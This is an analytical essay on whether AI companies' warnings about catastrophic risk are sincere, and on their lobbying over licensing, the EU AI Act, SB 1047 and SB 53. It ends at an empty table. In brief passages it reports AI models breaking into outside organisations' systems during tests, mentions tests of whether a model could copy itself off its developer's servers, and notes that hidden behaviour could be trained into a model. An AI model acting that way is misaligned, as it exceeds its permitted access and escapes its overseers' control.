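Most leaders of the big technology companies have played down fears about AI, though they would have reason to spread alarm about extinction if it served their companies. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about machines of human-level generality arriving. Jeff Bezos of Amazon said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord was overhyped. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, told a New Yorker writer in 2023 that AI was no different from how microwaves work. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked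 in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical."

Zuckerberg had a business reason to play down fears of AI. According to *Genius Makers*, a book by the journalist Cade Metz, he invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, and brought along Facebook researchers, including LeCun. He did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm by moving into AI. Lawmakers who are afraid of AI are more likely to regulate it, and a company that expects regulation to cost it money would rather they weren't afraid.

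Ng could answer that he had accused only those large companies that would rather not compete with open source. Nvidia sells chips to both open and closed developers, and Meta was giving its models away, so neither had reason to frighten anyone. But Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon in Anthropic. Both stood to gain from rules that held back free alternatives, yet their leaders played down the danger, which is harder for him to explain. (Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, did sign the extinction statement.) The loudest warnings came from people who had been worried before they founded their companies, so earlier worry is a better predictor of who warns than financial interest is.

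Altman's statements have changed more. In 2015 he called AI the greatest threat to humanity's existence, but in a November 2023 interview he said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct. His September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* names only one specific drawback, disruption of the labour market. By then OpenAI could raise money easily and had more to fear from regulators. He may have changed his mind as he watched the models develop, or adjusted his message to suit his interests. In November 2026 he changed direction again. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on the software engineer's blog Tech Trenches, describes an OpenAI essay, signed by Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman, that asks every leading lab to promise never to build superintelligence if doing so means losing control of it.

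By 2026 the leading closed-model companies had diverged in how often they talked about risk. The Financial Times counted words related to risk, regulation and safety in that year's official statements, social media posts and articles by Anthropic, OpenAI and their chief executives. Digital Today reported in June that Anthropic averaged 5 such words per 1,000 and OpenAI 0.6. Anthropic had used "risk" 336 times and "vulnerability" 128 times, compared with 30 and 10 for OpenAI.

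A rate eight times higher is a real difference in emphasis, but either a sincere company or a cynical one could produce it. Some of the words are ordinary technical vocabulary. Anthropic had spent that spring describing Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software security flaws, which programmers call vulnerabilities. The count is more useful as evidence against the broader charge that the leading companies raise the alarm together, because OpenAI was hardly raising it at all. In April, Altman had mocked how Anthropic announced Mythos, calling it a surprising marketing strategy and comparing it to telling people that you have built a bomb and are about to drop it on them.

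The count appeared just after the American government barred foreigners from using Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models, on security grounds. LeCun called Amodei's arguments "ridiculous fearmongering" and said he had brought the ban on himself. Anthropic stood to lose a good deal because its valuation, like OpenAI's, depended on customers around the world adopting its best models, according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026). If LeCun was right about the cause, the warnings turned out to be bad for Anthropic's business. That is little evidence that they were sincere, since a company that issued them cynically could have misjudged the result. A loss is evidence of belief only if the company could foresee it and issued the warnings anyway.

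### What the warnings cost and what they earned

Amodei claims that Anthropic has knowingly accepted such losses many times. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an October 2026 exchange in which Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed nine reasons to doubt the company. Amodei replied with decisions from the previous year that he said had been commercially expensive and good for safety, including strict filters against biological misuse, the delayed release of Mythos, a refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies, support for a California safety law and a fight with the Pentagon. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and considers the danger of extinction serious, agreed that these decisions had cost Anthropic a lot, but thought other considerations had forced the company to make several of them.

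Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is poor evidence of whether the company fears a catastrophe. It began when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Nolan, President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic gave up government business for a principle, so it is hard to believe the company is purely greedy. But a company could object to mass surveillance and still think the talk of extinction was nonsense.

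The Mythos delay is more relevant evidence. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, called it too dangerous for the public and let only a few partners use it until June. Amodei later wrote that the delay had probably lost the company much of its several-month lead over competitors. An earlier Tech Trenches post, *I Was Wrong About Anthropic*, gives a less flattering explanation, that Anthropic may not have had enough computing capacity to offer a large new model to everyone. Its existing service had suffered 42 major outages in 90 days that spring, and the company was quietly economising on computing. Both explanations could be true, and an outsider cannot tell how much each contributed.

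Withholding a model also advertises it. EFF, the digital civil liberties group, thought Anthropic had fed public anxiety by calling Mythos too dangerous to release, and urged regulators to cut through the hype. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes forecasters who took the decision to withhold Mythos as evidence that AI had reached a dangerous level of capability. Customers could draw the same conclusion and want the model more. The decision was costly but also good publicity, so it is weaker evidence that Anthropic believed its own warning than an equally costly decision that nobody noticed would be.

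On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and safeguards. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it had freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

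*Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date or could check when training began. It accepted that something had been delayed, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement. They also joined several widely tracked stock indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the announcement, but investors at least did not treat the delay as a serious loss.

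He also compared the dates of Anthropic's warnings with its business calendar. In June a co-founder published an essay on AI that builds itself, three days after the company filed confidentially to go public. In September Amodei called for a slower pace ten days before Anthropic released a new model. The blogger admits he cannot prove that anyone planned the timing. The pattern is also weaker evidence than it looks, because when a company releases models every few weeks and goes public in the same year, almost anything it publishes will come close to a launch or a financing. To make the case, he would need to compare these dates with those of Anthropic's other publications.

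One of Calvin's complaints is more serious. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for handling dangerous models, and dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. A company that feared catastrophe but expected its rivals to carry on regardless might well drop such a promise, and so might a company that had never meant to keep it. Either way, the old commitment had some value as evidence because keeping it could have been expensive, and Anthropic removed it as that was becoming more likely. The November delay was voluntary, and the company can end it at any time.

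### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's prospectus lets readers compare what the company tells the public with what it tells potential investors. In it, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, from Boston 25 News, counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page document, compared with 38 in a SpaceX filing of more than 250 pages.

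The risk warnings in Anthropic's IPO filing are weaker evidence of what its executives believe than they may seem. Companies going public routinely disclose a wide range of risks, as Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Investors can sue over a danger that a company left out, so its lawyers have good reason to include one whether or not the executives worry about it.

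The filing's tone may be more revealing than the page count. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated controlling its models mostly as a routine problem. In his reading, it played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. So Anthropic did sound calmer in front of investors, as it would if it had exaggerated the risk elsewhere. But a company that believed its public warnings would also have a reason to soften them for people about to buy its shares. The calmer tone does count against the idea that Anthropic talks about extinction to excite investors, since it played down the danger in the document meant for them.

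Anthropic has played down risks in other settings too. After its models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests, it wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked back the letter. A firm trying to spread fear would be unlikely to play down such incidents. More likely, Anthropic does what is commercially ordinary, speaking freely about the dangers of AI in general but becoming defensive about its own products.

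Motivated reasoning fits that pattern well. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei believes what he says, but declines to say the same of Altman or Musk. He objects that Amodei's concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions" and that every rule Amodei proposes benefits Anthropic. Karpf notes that Amodei's worry led him to call for a slowdown but not to put off selling shares.

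If self-interest has biased Amodei's beliefs, it may have made them more reassuring. He believes that AI could be disastrous, that careful builders can make the risk very small, and that a careful company does the most good as a leading developer. The first belief is awkward for someone in his position, but the other two allow him to stay in business. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks AI can be built safely, or of how he would find out that he was wrong.

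Other people who fear extinction are harsher. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September proposal to slowing to 50 km/h. After reading about the 14-day wait, he revised the 50 to 85. Unlike Ng, who thinks the profit motive led companies to overstate the danger, Häggström complains that Anthropic has described the danger correctly but does almost nothing about it.

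### Why a motive does not refute an argument

Even if everything the critics say about motives were true, it would not follow that AI is safe. Rejecting a claim because of its source is the genetic fallacy. A garage owner who says your tyres are worn would like to sell you new ones, but you can measure the tread yourself. Andreessen also accepted that a motive does not make a claim false.

A speaker's motives matter when you can't check a claim and have to take their word for it. Warnings about AI include both arguments that anyone can check and claims that have to be taken on trust. Anyone can examine Good's reasoning about machines that design machines without knowing who employed him. But when Amodei writes that Anthropic has seen worrying results in trials of whether its models help people make biological weapons, outsiders who cannot inspect the trials have to rely on him. His motives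 stop mattering if independent researchers repeat the work.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much to discount a company's warning. Suppose someone gives a serious danger a 10% probability before hearing a company warn of it, and the company would warn 60% of the time whether or not the danger was real. In 1,000 such situations, the danger would be real in 100. The company would warn in 60 of those and in 540 of the 900 harmless ones. Of the 600 warnings, 60 would be correct, so hearing one should leave the probability at 10%.

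Now suppose that the company warns in 60% of the dangerous situations but only 20% of the harmless ones. That makes 60 correct warnings and 180 false alarms, and 60 out of 240 is 25%. In the language of odds, the listener began at 1 to 9. The warning was three times likelier if the danger was real, so the odds become 3 to 9, which is again 25%. Everything depends on that multiplier, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio:

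odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of a warning if it is not)

If a company would warn of danger whether or not it existed, a listener who put the risk at 10% before the warning should still put it at 10% afterward. For the profit motive to make the danger less likely, critics would have to show that companies are more likely to warn when there is no danger, and none of them has argued that. Proof of a motive is therefore a reason to disregard the warning and judge the risk on the other evidence.

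A sincere warning is not necessarily strong evidence of danger either. If someone became convinced of the danger years ago and would keep warning whatever the experiments found, their warnings are as uninformative as a cynic's. For judging the danger, whether Amodei believes his warnings matters less than whether he would have stopped giving them if the evidence had come out differently. Expensive decisions such as the Mythos delay show at best that he believes in the danger. How much his belief counts as evidence of the danger depends on how good his judgement is.

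The number of people warning can also mislead. Three warnings that each triple the odds would take a listener from 10% to 75%, but only if the three people reached their views independently. If two of them were repeating the third, the listener should only go to 25%. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the leading labs have read the same papers and in some cases worked together, so several hundred signatures on a one-sentence statement are much weaker evidence than several hundred independent opinions.

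### The critics' own stakes

The same reasoning applies to reassurance. If a company would call AI safe whether or not it was, its saying so is not evidence that AI is safe. Most of the people who made the charge also had reason to want others to be calm about AI.

Meta's position has changed with its business. In July 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to AI models was not how Meta made its money, so publishing Llama's weights did not undercut its revenue. Publishing them also brought in the outside improvements that Sernau had described in his Google memo. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Meta later developed closed models alongside its open ones.

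That change is awkward for Meta under either explanation. If Zuckerberg had come to believe that some models were too dangerous to publish, he had moved toward the people LeCun accused of fear-mongering, after once calling such fears hysterical himself. His testimony would carry unusual weight because it contradicted years of his own statements. If Meta had simply decided that its best models were worth more closed, it was using safety as a cover for a commercial decision, which is what LeCun, its chief scientist, had accused others of doing.

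Nvidia has a commercial interest in keeping open models unrestricted. In July 2026 Huang published a letter against "premature restrictions" on downloadable models, which 25 companies signed, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the original signatories. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) explains that Google and Amazon can run closed models on chips they design themselves. Businesses and regional cloud providers that run open models themselves don't have their own chips, and many of them buy from Nvidia. Huang has said that open models already produce one in every four tokens, the fragments of text in which AI output is measured. Nvidia also sells to the closed developers, so its largest loss would come from a rule that slowed AI development as a whole.

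Tom's Hardware remarked that none of the signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Microsoft is a partial exception, since it resells OpenAI's models to its cloud customers, but otherwise the industry split over the letter much as Ng's theory would predict. Companies that gain from open models defended them, and the three largest sellers of closed models did not sign at first. Commercial interest explains both groups' positions equally well, so the theory gives no reason to trust one over the other.

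Andreessen Horowitz invested in the open-weight developer Mistral within weeks of Mozilla's statement in 2023. It has also held shares in OpenAI, so its interests are mixed, though nearly all of its companies would gain from lighter regulation. The start-ups in Ng's AI Fund benefit from cheap models to build on and would be hurt by the licensing he warned about. In 2024 he joined the board of Amazon, a large shareholder in Anthropic, which gave him a small stake in the other side of the dispute.

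LeCun has since left Meta and now has his own company, which is trying to build AI on different principles from today's language models. He therefore profits if investors share his belief that language models will never reach human-level intelligence, a belief that also makes current AI seem less dangerous. But he had expressed doubts about language models long before he had a company to fund. The same points apply to him as to Amodei: he very probably means what he says, his belief suits his business, and his assurances carry little weight until someone tests them.

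A statement is stronger evidence when it goes against the speaker's interest. Mark Surman of Mozilla wanted binding rules to cover open-source developers, presumably including his own organisation. Andreessen had investments to protect, yet he conceded that AI would help criminals and terrorists. If an investor in his position would be ten times likelier to concede this when it was true than when it was false, a listener who had thought it 10% likely should now think it about 53% likely. His confidence that AI will not kill everyone serves his interest, so it should barely change the listener's estimate.

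## What the companies lobbied for from 2023 to 2025

Lobbying is easier to check than motives because many of the requests companies make to governments become public. In October 2023, when LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying, Altman had already asked the United States Senate to license powerful AI models. His company had also been asking European officials for lighter rules since 2022.

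Critics claimed that the companies sought rules against open rivals. Nobody disputes that the companies lobbied, so testing the claim means asking how each proposal would have affected a developer that publishes its weights.

### Altman's proposal for a licence

On 16 May 2023 Altman appeared before a Senate subcommittee with Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry. Senator John Kennedy asked each of them for two or three reforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. Altman first proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also wanted independent audits, and safety tests that a model would have to pass before release, including a test of whether it could copy itself out of its developer's computers.

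Altman (2023) was more cautious in his prepared statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, where he asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". Unlike a licence, registration does not require a developer to get permission.

Neither version said where the threshold would be. When Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him, Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computing used in training, which regulators could adjust as methods improved, but he would have preferred a list of dangerous abilities. He gave two examples off the cuff: the ability to change a person's behaviour or beliefs, and the ability to help create new biological agents. The second category is narrow, but the first could cover almost any fluent chatbot, including ones built on Llama, so a law based on it would have reached the hobbyists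 Altman said he wanted to spare. However, he told another senator that licensing was meant for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work, and not for what models could do at the time.

He told Ossoff that a new law should not stop start-ups, open-source models or researchers working at a smaller scale, and he later said that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. But he said open-source developers would still have to "comply with things", because a smaller model can also do great harm. Mollman quoted that phrase alongside Gurley's accusation.

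Altman asked for open models below the threshold to be left mostly alone, which counts against the lobbying claim, but he offered no exemption for those above it. Nobody can recall published weights, so an agency that wanted its power to revoke licences to be effective would probably refuse to let developers publish frontier weights. His scheme could easily have become a ban on publishing the weights of the most capable models, though he didn't propose one.

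The senators recognised the danger of regulatory capture independently of Andreessen. Marcus warned them about rules that look like action but "keep out the little players". Senator Josh Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate, and suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. Senator Cory Booker asked whether Altman worried about a few companies dominating AI. Altman replied that only a small number would be able to build the most advanced models, and that this had dangers but also benefits, because the authorities would have fewer companies to watch. This argument for oversight also favours OpenAI. Altman acknowledged in his written statement that OpenAI kept its most powerful models on its own servers partly to protect its intellectual property.

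Microsoft went further than OpenAI. Later that May, its president, Brad Smith, called for licensing both highly capable models and the data centres that run them. In September, Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal included a licensing scheme in their outline for an AI law, and Smith praised it at a hearing. Congress never passed the scheme. Google, whose AI laboratory Hassabis runs, by contrast argued against a single AI regulator in a June filing with the Commerce Department. It wanted to leave the work to existing agencies, with help from the government's standards institute.

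Amodei testified in July and asked for mandatory testing and auditing of powerful new models. He was blunter than Altman about open models. He said small and medium-sized ones were fine, but he thought publishing ever larger ones was a dangerous path. Of the three men LeCun named, Altman had asked for licences, Amodei had warned senators about future open models, and Hassabis's company had opposed the agency that would have issued the licences.

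### Lighter rules in Brussels

The European Union's AI Act puts heavy duties, such as human oversight and detailed record-keeping, on systems it classes as high-risk. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used documents TIME obtained under freedom of information rules to describe what OpenAI wanted from the law. Three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in June 2022. According to the Commission's record, they worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default.

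That September the company sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3, an earlier model than the ones behind ChatGPT, was not itself high-risk, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. The company asked lawmakers to drop an amendment covering systems whose text or images people might mistake for human work. It also wanted to be free to make urgent safety updates without waiting for a new official assessment, and it sought exceptions for some education and employment uses, such as drafting exam questions for a teacher to choose from.

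The draft that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not contain the amendment. It gave the makers of foundation models, large general-purpose models such as GPT-4, a shorter list of duties. OpenAI told TIME that it had supported this separate category. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaigning group, concluded that the company "got what they asked for". It is uncertain how much OpenAI influenced the outcome, because Google and Microsoft had been lobbying in the same direction and had far more contacts in Brussels.

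The contrast with Altman's testimony looks bad, but the two positions are not strictly contradictory. OpenAI wrote its paper eight months before the Senate hearing and before it had released ChatGPT, and the licences Altman proposed were for more powerful models. A company could sincerely want strict rules for future systems and light ones for GPT-3. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI's paper described its safeguards at length and called its approach industry-leading, yet the company balked when lawmakers proposed to make such measures a legal minimum. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he later withdrew the remark.

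The rules OpenAI asked for in Europe would have helped open developers too. Meta's Llama is also a general-purpose model, so lighter rules for the makers of such models would benefit Meta as well. The burden would shift to the businesses that use a model to sort job applicants or mark exams, many of them smaller than the company that built it. This may well be regulatory capture, in the sense that the public gets weaker protection than it should, but it doesn't shut out open competitors.

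Some of the most effective lobbying came from Mistral, which publishes its models' weights. It opened a Brussels office in the summer of 2023 and put Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs, in charge of its relations with the EU. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* credits him with a key role in turning the French government against regulating foundation models. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) notes that O also became a shareholder in Mistral. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for foundation models.

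In *Byte by byte* (2023), Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, accused large American technology companies of using privileged access to weaken the rules for foundation models in the last stage of the negotiations. A few months later, the group (2024) concluded that Mistral and a German start-up, Aleph Alpha, had swayed the outcome by working through their national governments, which wanted European champions. It also calculated that 78 percent of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. That figure indicates how much access companies had, but not what they asked for.

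Mistral's business plans fit poorly with its calls for European independence. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reported that the company was negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it lobbied to weaken the EU AI Act. The two companies announced the deal in February 2024, and on the same day Mistral launched its best model as a closed service. The final Act kept binding duties for general-purpose models but exempted free, open ones from some of the paperwork unless they are powerful enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk.

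### California's SB 1047

Testimony commits companies to little, but a bill that Californian state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, SB 1047, forced them to take a position on legal text. The bill addressed catastrophes, and its final version defined "critical harm" as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or harm of similar gravity from an AI system acting largely by itself.

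The first draft applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, the same threshold Biden's executive order had set for reporting to the government. It also applied to any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much computing in 2024. Small developers worried about this second condition with good reason, because the same performance takes less computing as training methods improve. A few years later, a developer might spend far less to match a model that cost $100 million to train in 2024, and the law would have covered both models.

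Wiener replaced that condition with a cost threshold, so the final bill covered only models that took more than 10^26 calculations and cost more than $100 million to train. No open-weight model known at the time came close to the compute threshold. Meta's largest, Llama 3.1 405B, had taken about 3.8 × 10^25 calculations, or 38 percent of it. Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would probably all have exceeded both thresholds with later models.

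A developer above the threshold would have had to write a safety plan before training a model, protect its weights from theft, assess whether it could cause critical harms before releasing it, and take reasonable care to prevent those harms. From 2026, the developer would also have needed a yearly outside audit. The bill also included protections for employees who reported dangers and plans for a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

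The bill also affected open models directly by requiring developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The early wording could be read as covering every copy, including those strangers had downloaded, which no open developer could shut down. The amended bill limited the duty to training runs and to models and modified versions under the developer's own control, so it no longer covered copies that others had downloaded.

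Responsibility for modified models took longer to settle. Under the first draft, the original developer remained responsible however much someone else had changed the model. Amendments moved that responsibility to anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 calculations and spent more than $10 million doing so. A person who spent $100 on one of the add-ons in Sernau's memo would have had no duties, because those would have stayed with the company that trained the original model.

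That protected tinkerers but left Meta with a problem, since removing a model's refusals costs far less than $10 million. Meta would have had to take reasonable care that a model it published did not help anyone cause a critical harm, even after someone else had retrained it. It could have argued that it had taken such care, or that the model gave no more help than public information, which the bill excluded. But nobody knew how a court would judge a developer that released weights knowing that the safeguards could be removed cheaply. No amendment resolved this uncertainty, which was the best objection to the bill for the largest open models.

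Opponents also made false claims. Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, organised a letter in June 2024 in which more than a hundred founders warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee the misuse of their software. The bill contained no such offence. At that stage it required developers of covered models to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Perjury in California means wilfully stating something you know to be false, so an honest mistake about what a model could do would not have qualified. A start-up with no covered model had nothing to certify. In August Wiener removed the perjury clause, leaving the bill with no criminal penalties.

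For a first violation, California's attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or about $10 million if that computing cost $100 million. For later violations, the limit was 30 percent. The August amendments restricted these penalties mainly to cases where harm had occurred or was imminent. They also dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and required developers to take reasonable care instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe.

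Several of these changes came from Anthropic. In July it had offered to support the bill if Wiener removed the state's power to enforce detailed safety requirements before anything had gone wrong. After the amendments, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he was not certain. Anthropic is the company critics most often accuse of wanting regulation, yet it used its influence to weaken this bill.

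OpenAI opposed the bill even after the amendments. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that rules on such risks should come from the federal government and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. Google and Meta also opposed it. Meta argued that nobody could publish a model if they remained responsible for what strangers did with it. Andreessen Horowitz lobbied hard against the bill, and LeCun and Ng both attacked it publicly. Elon Musk surprised many people by supporting it, and more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies asked Newsom to sign it.

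Two of the three companies LeCun had accused, OpenAI and Google, joined him in opposing SB 1047, the most important American bill of the period. The bill would have put open rivals at a disadvantage, because OpenAI and Google could monitor and shut down their own models, while Meta would have struggled to show that its published ones were safe. Perhaps the two companies thought the bill would hurt them more than the damage to Meta would help them, or they feared that other states would copy it. They might still have welcomed a federal licensing law of their own design. But a company set on using safety rules against open models would at least have stayed quiet about SB 1047.

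Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that its rules did not depend on whether a model was used in a risky setting. The first objection was little help to defenders of open models, because a law based on it would cover the small developers that Wiener had spent months exempting.

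### Federal rules and political money

By 2025 OpenAI had stopped asking for licences. In March, in its proposals to the White House for a national AI plan, it asked for relief from the hundreds of AI bills before state legislatures. In return, it proposed that companies would voluntarily work with the federal government on testing and security. In May Altman testified in the Senate again, alongside executives from Microsoft, the chip company AMD, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, summarised their message as a request for a hands-off approach. Altman said that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful models would be disastrous for America's lead, although he had proposed a form of government approval himself two years earlier.

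Fortune (2025) called the new testimony "worlds away" from the old. The hearings' subjects explain some of the difference, since the first was about oversight and the second was about competition with China. A new president had also revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. Altman may have adjusted his testimony to what politicians wanted to hear both times. If so, his 2023 proposal is weaker evidence of a plan to shut out competitors than LeCun took it to be, and also weaker evidence of concern about safety.

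One of OpenAI's March requests fits the critics' claim better than anything Altman said in 2023, because the company asked governments to restrict its strongest open competitor, whatever its reasons. OpenAI described DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory whose free model had shaken American markets in January, as subsidised and controlled by the Chinese state. It urged the United States and its allies to prohibit Chinese models that threaten privacy and security. DeepSeek's weights were then among the best available to download. A user who runs them on a private machine sends no data to China, so the privacy argument applies mainly to DeepSeek's own app. The security argument is stronger, because a developer might train hidden behaviour into a model.

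Anthropic pressed for tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China. These would also slow Chinese developers of open models, but they would slow Chinese developers of closed models just as much. American officials had imposed the first of these controls in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The fight over Chinese open models grew much larger in 2026.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Andreessen Horowitz supported the idea. Amodei published an article against it, arguing that ten years was too long and that Congress should instead require companies to disclose how they test for dangers. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

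Wiener returned with a milder bill, SB 53. It required the largest developers to publish their safety policies, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but left out the shutdown duty and the special liability for modified models. A revenue threshold exempted start-ups from its main duties. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Newsom without endorsing the bill, asking that California treat companies as compliant if they had signed up to the European code of practice or a federal testing agreement. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September. Andreessen Horowitz acknowledged some good provisions but objected that the bill still regulated how companies develop AI. Newsom signed it on 29 September, a year after his veto.

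Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture about two weeks later. He was right that the company had sought regulation, and SB 53 suited it because Anthropic already published most of what the law requires. An expert interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) had already described the strategy, in which a large company gets its existing practices written into law so that competitors have to match them. The competitors here were mostly OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. A company could comply with SB 53 and still publish its model weights.

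In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, became the main backers of Leading the Future, a super PAC that started with more than $100 million. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. The organisers wanted one national AI policy instead of separate state laws. In November they chose their first target, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a safety bill much like Wiener's and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own funds that year, though Birhane and colleagues also count Mark Zuckerberg among the founders of Leading the Future.

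Brockman gave the money personally, so his donation doesn't commit OpenAI. It is still hard to reconcile with Marc Andreessen's picture of AI bosses as bootleggers, since two years later his firm and OpenAI's president were funding the same campaign against regulation. In December President Trump gave them part of what they wanted with an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal a state's laws, although Birhane and colleagues describe the order as a ban.

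### What people who watch lobbyists think

Public documents don't capture what companies say in private conversations. To help fill this gap, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. They spoke to congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States, with four interviews in Europe. They asked what goals AI regulation should have and which companies were trying to influence it, then showed interviewees a list of methods of influence and asked which mattered most.

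The study's definition of capture covers keeping rules weak as well as keeping rivals out. Most interviewees worried about weak rules or none. Only three of the 17 interviews touched on companies using AI policy to affect competition. One expert thought that companies were not yet trying to use regulation to keep out competitors because they had not yet made much money from their products. Another said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured American AI policy, though many were uneasy about its influence.

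When asked about methods, people in 15 interviews mentioned agenda-setting, which includes spreading arguments against regulation and steering officials toward some problems and away from others. People in 13 interviews mentioned direct advocacy, and people in 10 were concerned about companies shaping academic research. The critics could claim some support from this, because a company that steers officials' attention toward extinction risk and away from market power is setting the agenda. But interviewees mostly described pressure against regulation. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. OpenAI's record in Brussels is a good example.

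The study relied on only seventeen interviews, and the researchers found interviewees partly through their own contacts. They approached nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models, so the study lacks the people who knew best what the companies wanted. Showing interviewees a list of methods may have suggested answers to them. The interviews also took place around the time Wiener introduced SB 1047, so they cannot cover the fights of the next two years. Still, the interviewees' jobs gave them no obvious reason to protect OpenAI, and some of them should have heard if its lobbyists had been asking Congress to restrict open models.

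Birhane and colleagues looked for capture in news coverage that reaches into 2025. They listed 27 methods of capture and found 249 instances in 100 articles, 75 of them from Reuters. The arguments that most often accompanied these methods all opposed regulation: that it stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires lighter regulation. Warnings of catastrophe were not among them, though they should have been if fear were the industry's main lobbying tool. The researchers say their study is descriptive and cannot measure how much capture occurs. News stories also over-represent whatever journalists find interesting.

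*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reaches a similar view from the opposite political direction. It is sceptical of a central AI regulator and warns that one could be captured, but it finds that technology companies in recent decades have rarely lobbied for regulation to protect them from competitors. They have more often turned existing rules to their advantage.

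The lobbying claim is therefore partly true, mostly for 2023. OpenAI and Microsoft asked for a licensing system that could have kept frontier models closed, and OpenAI later asked for limits on Chinese models. Google's record barely supports the claim. From 2024 onward, the accused companies spent much of their effort resisting rules, often alongside the investors who had accused them. Anthropic is the main exception, and the state law it backed lets developers publish their weights.

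| Company | Proposal | Position | Likely effect on open models |
|---|---|---|---|
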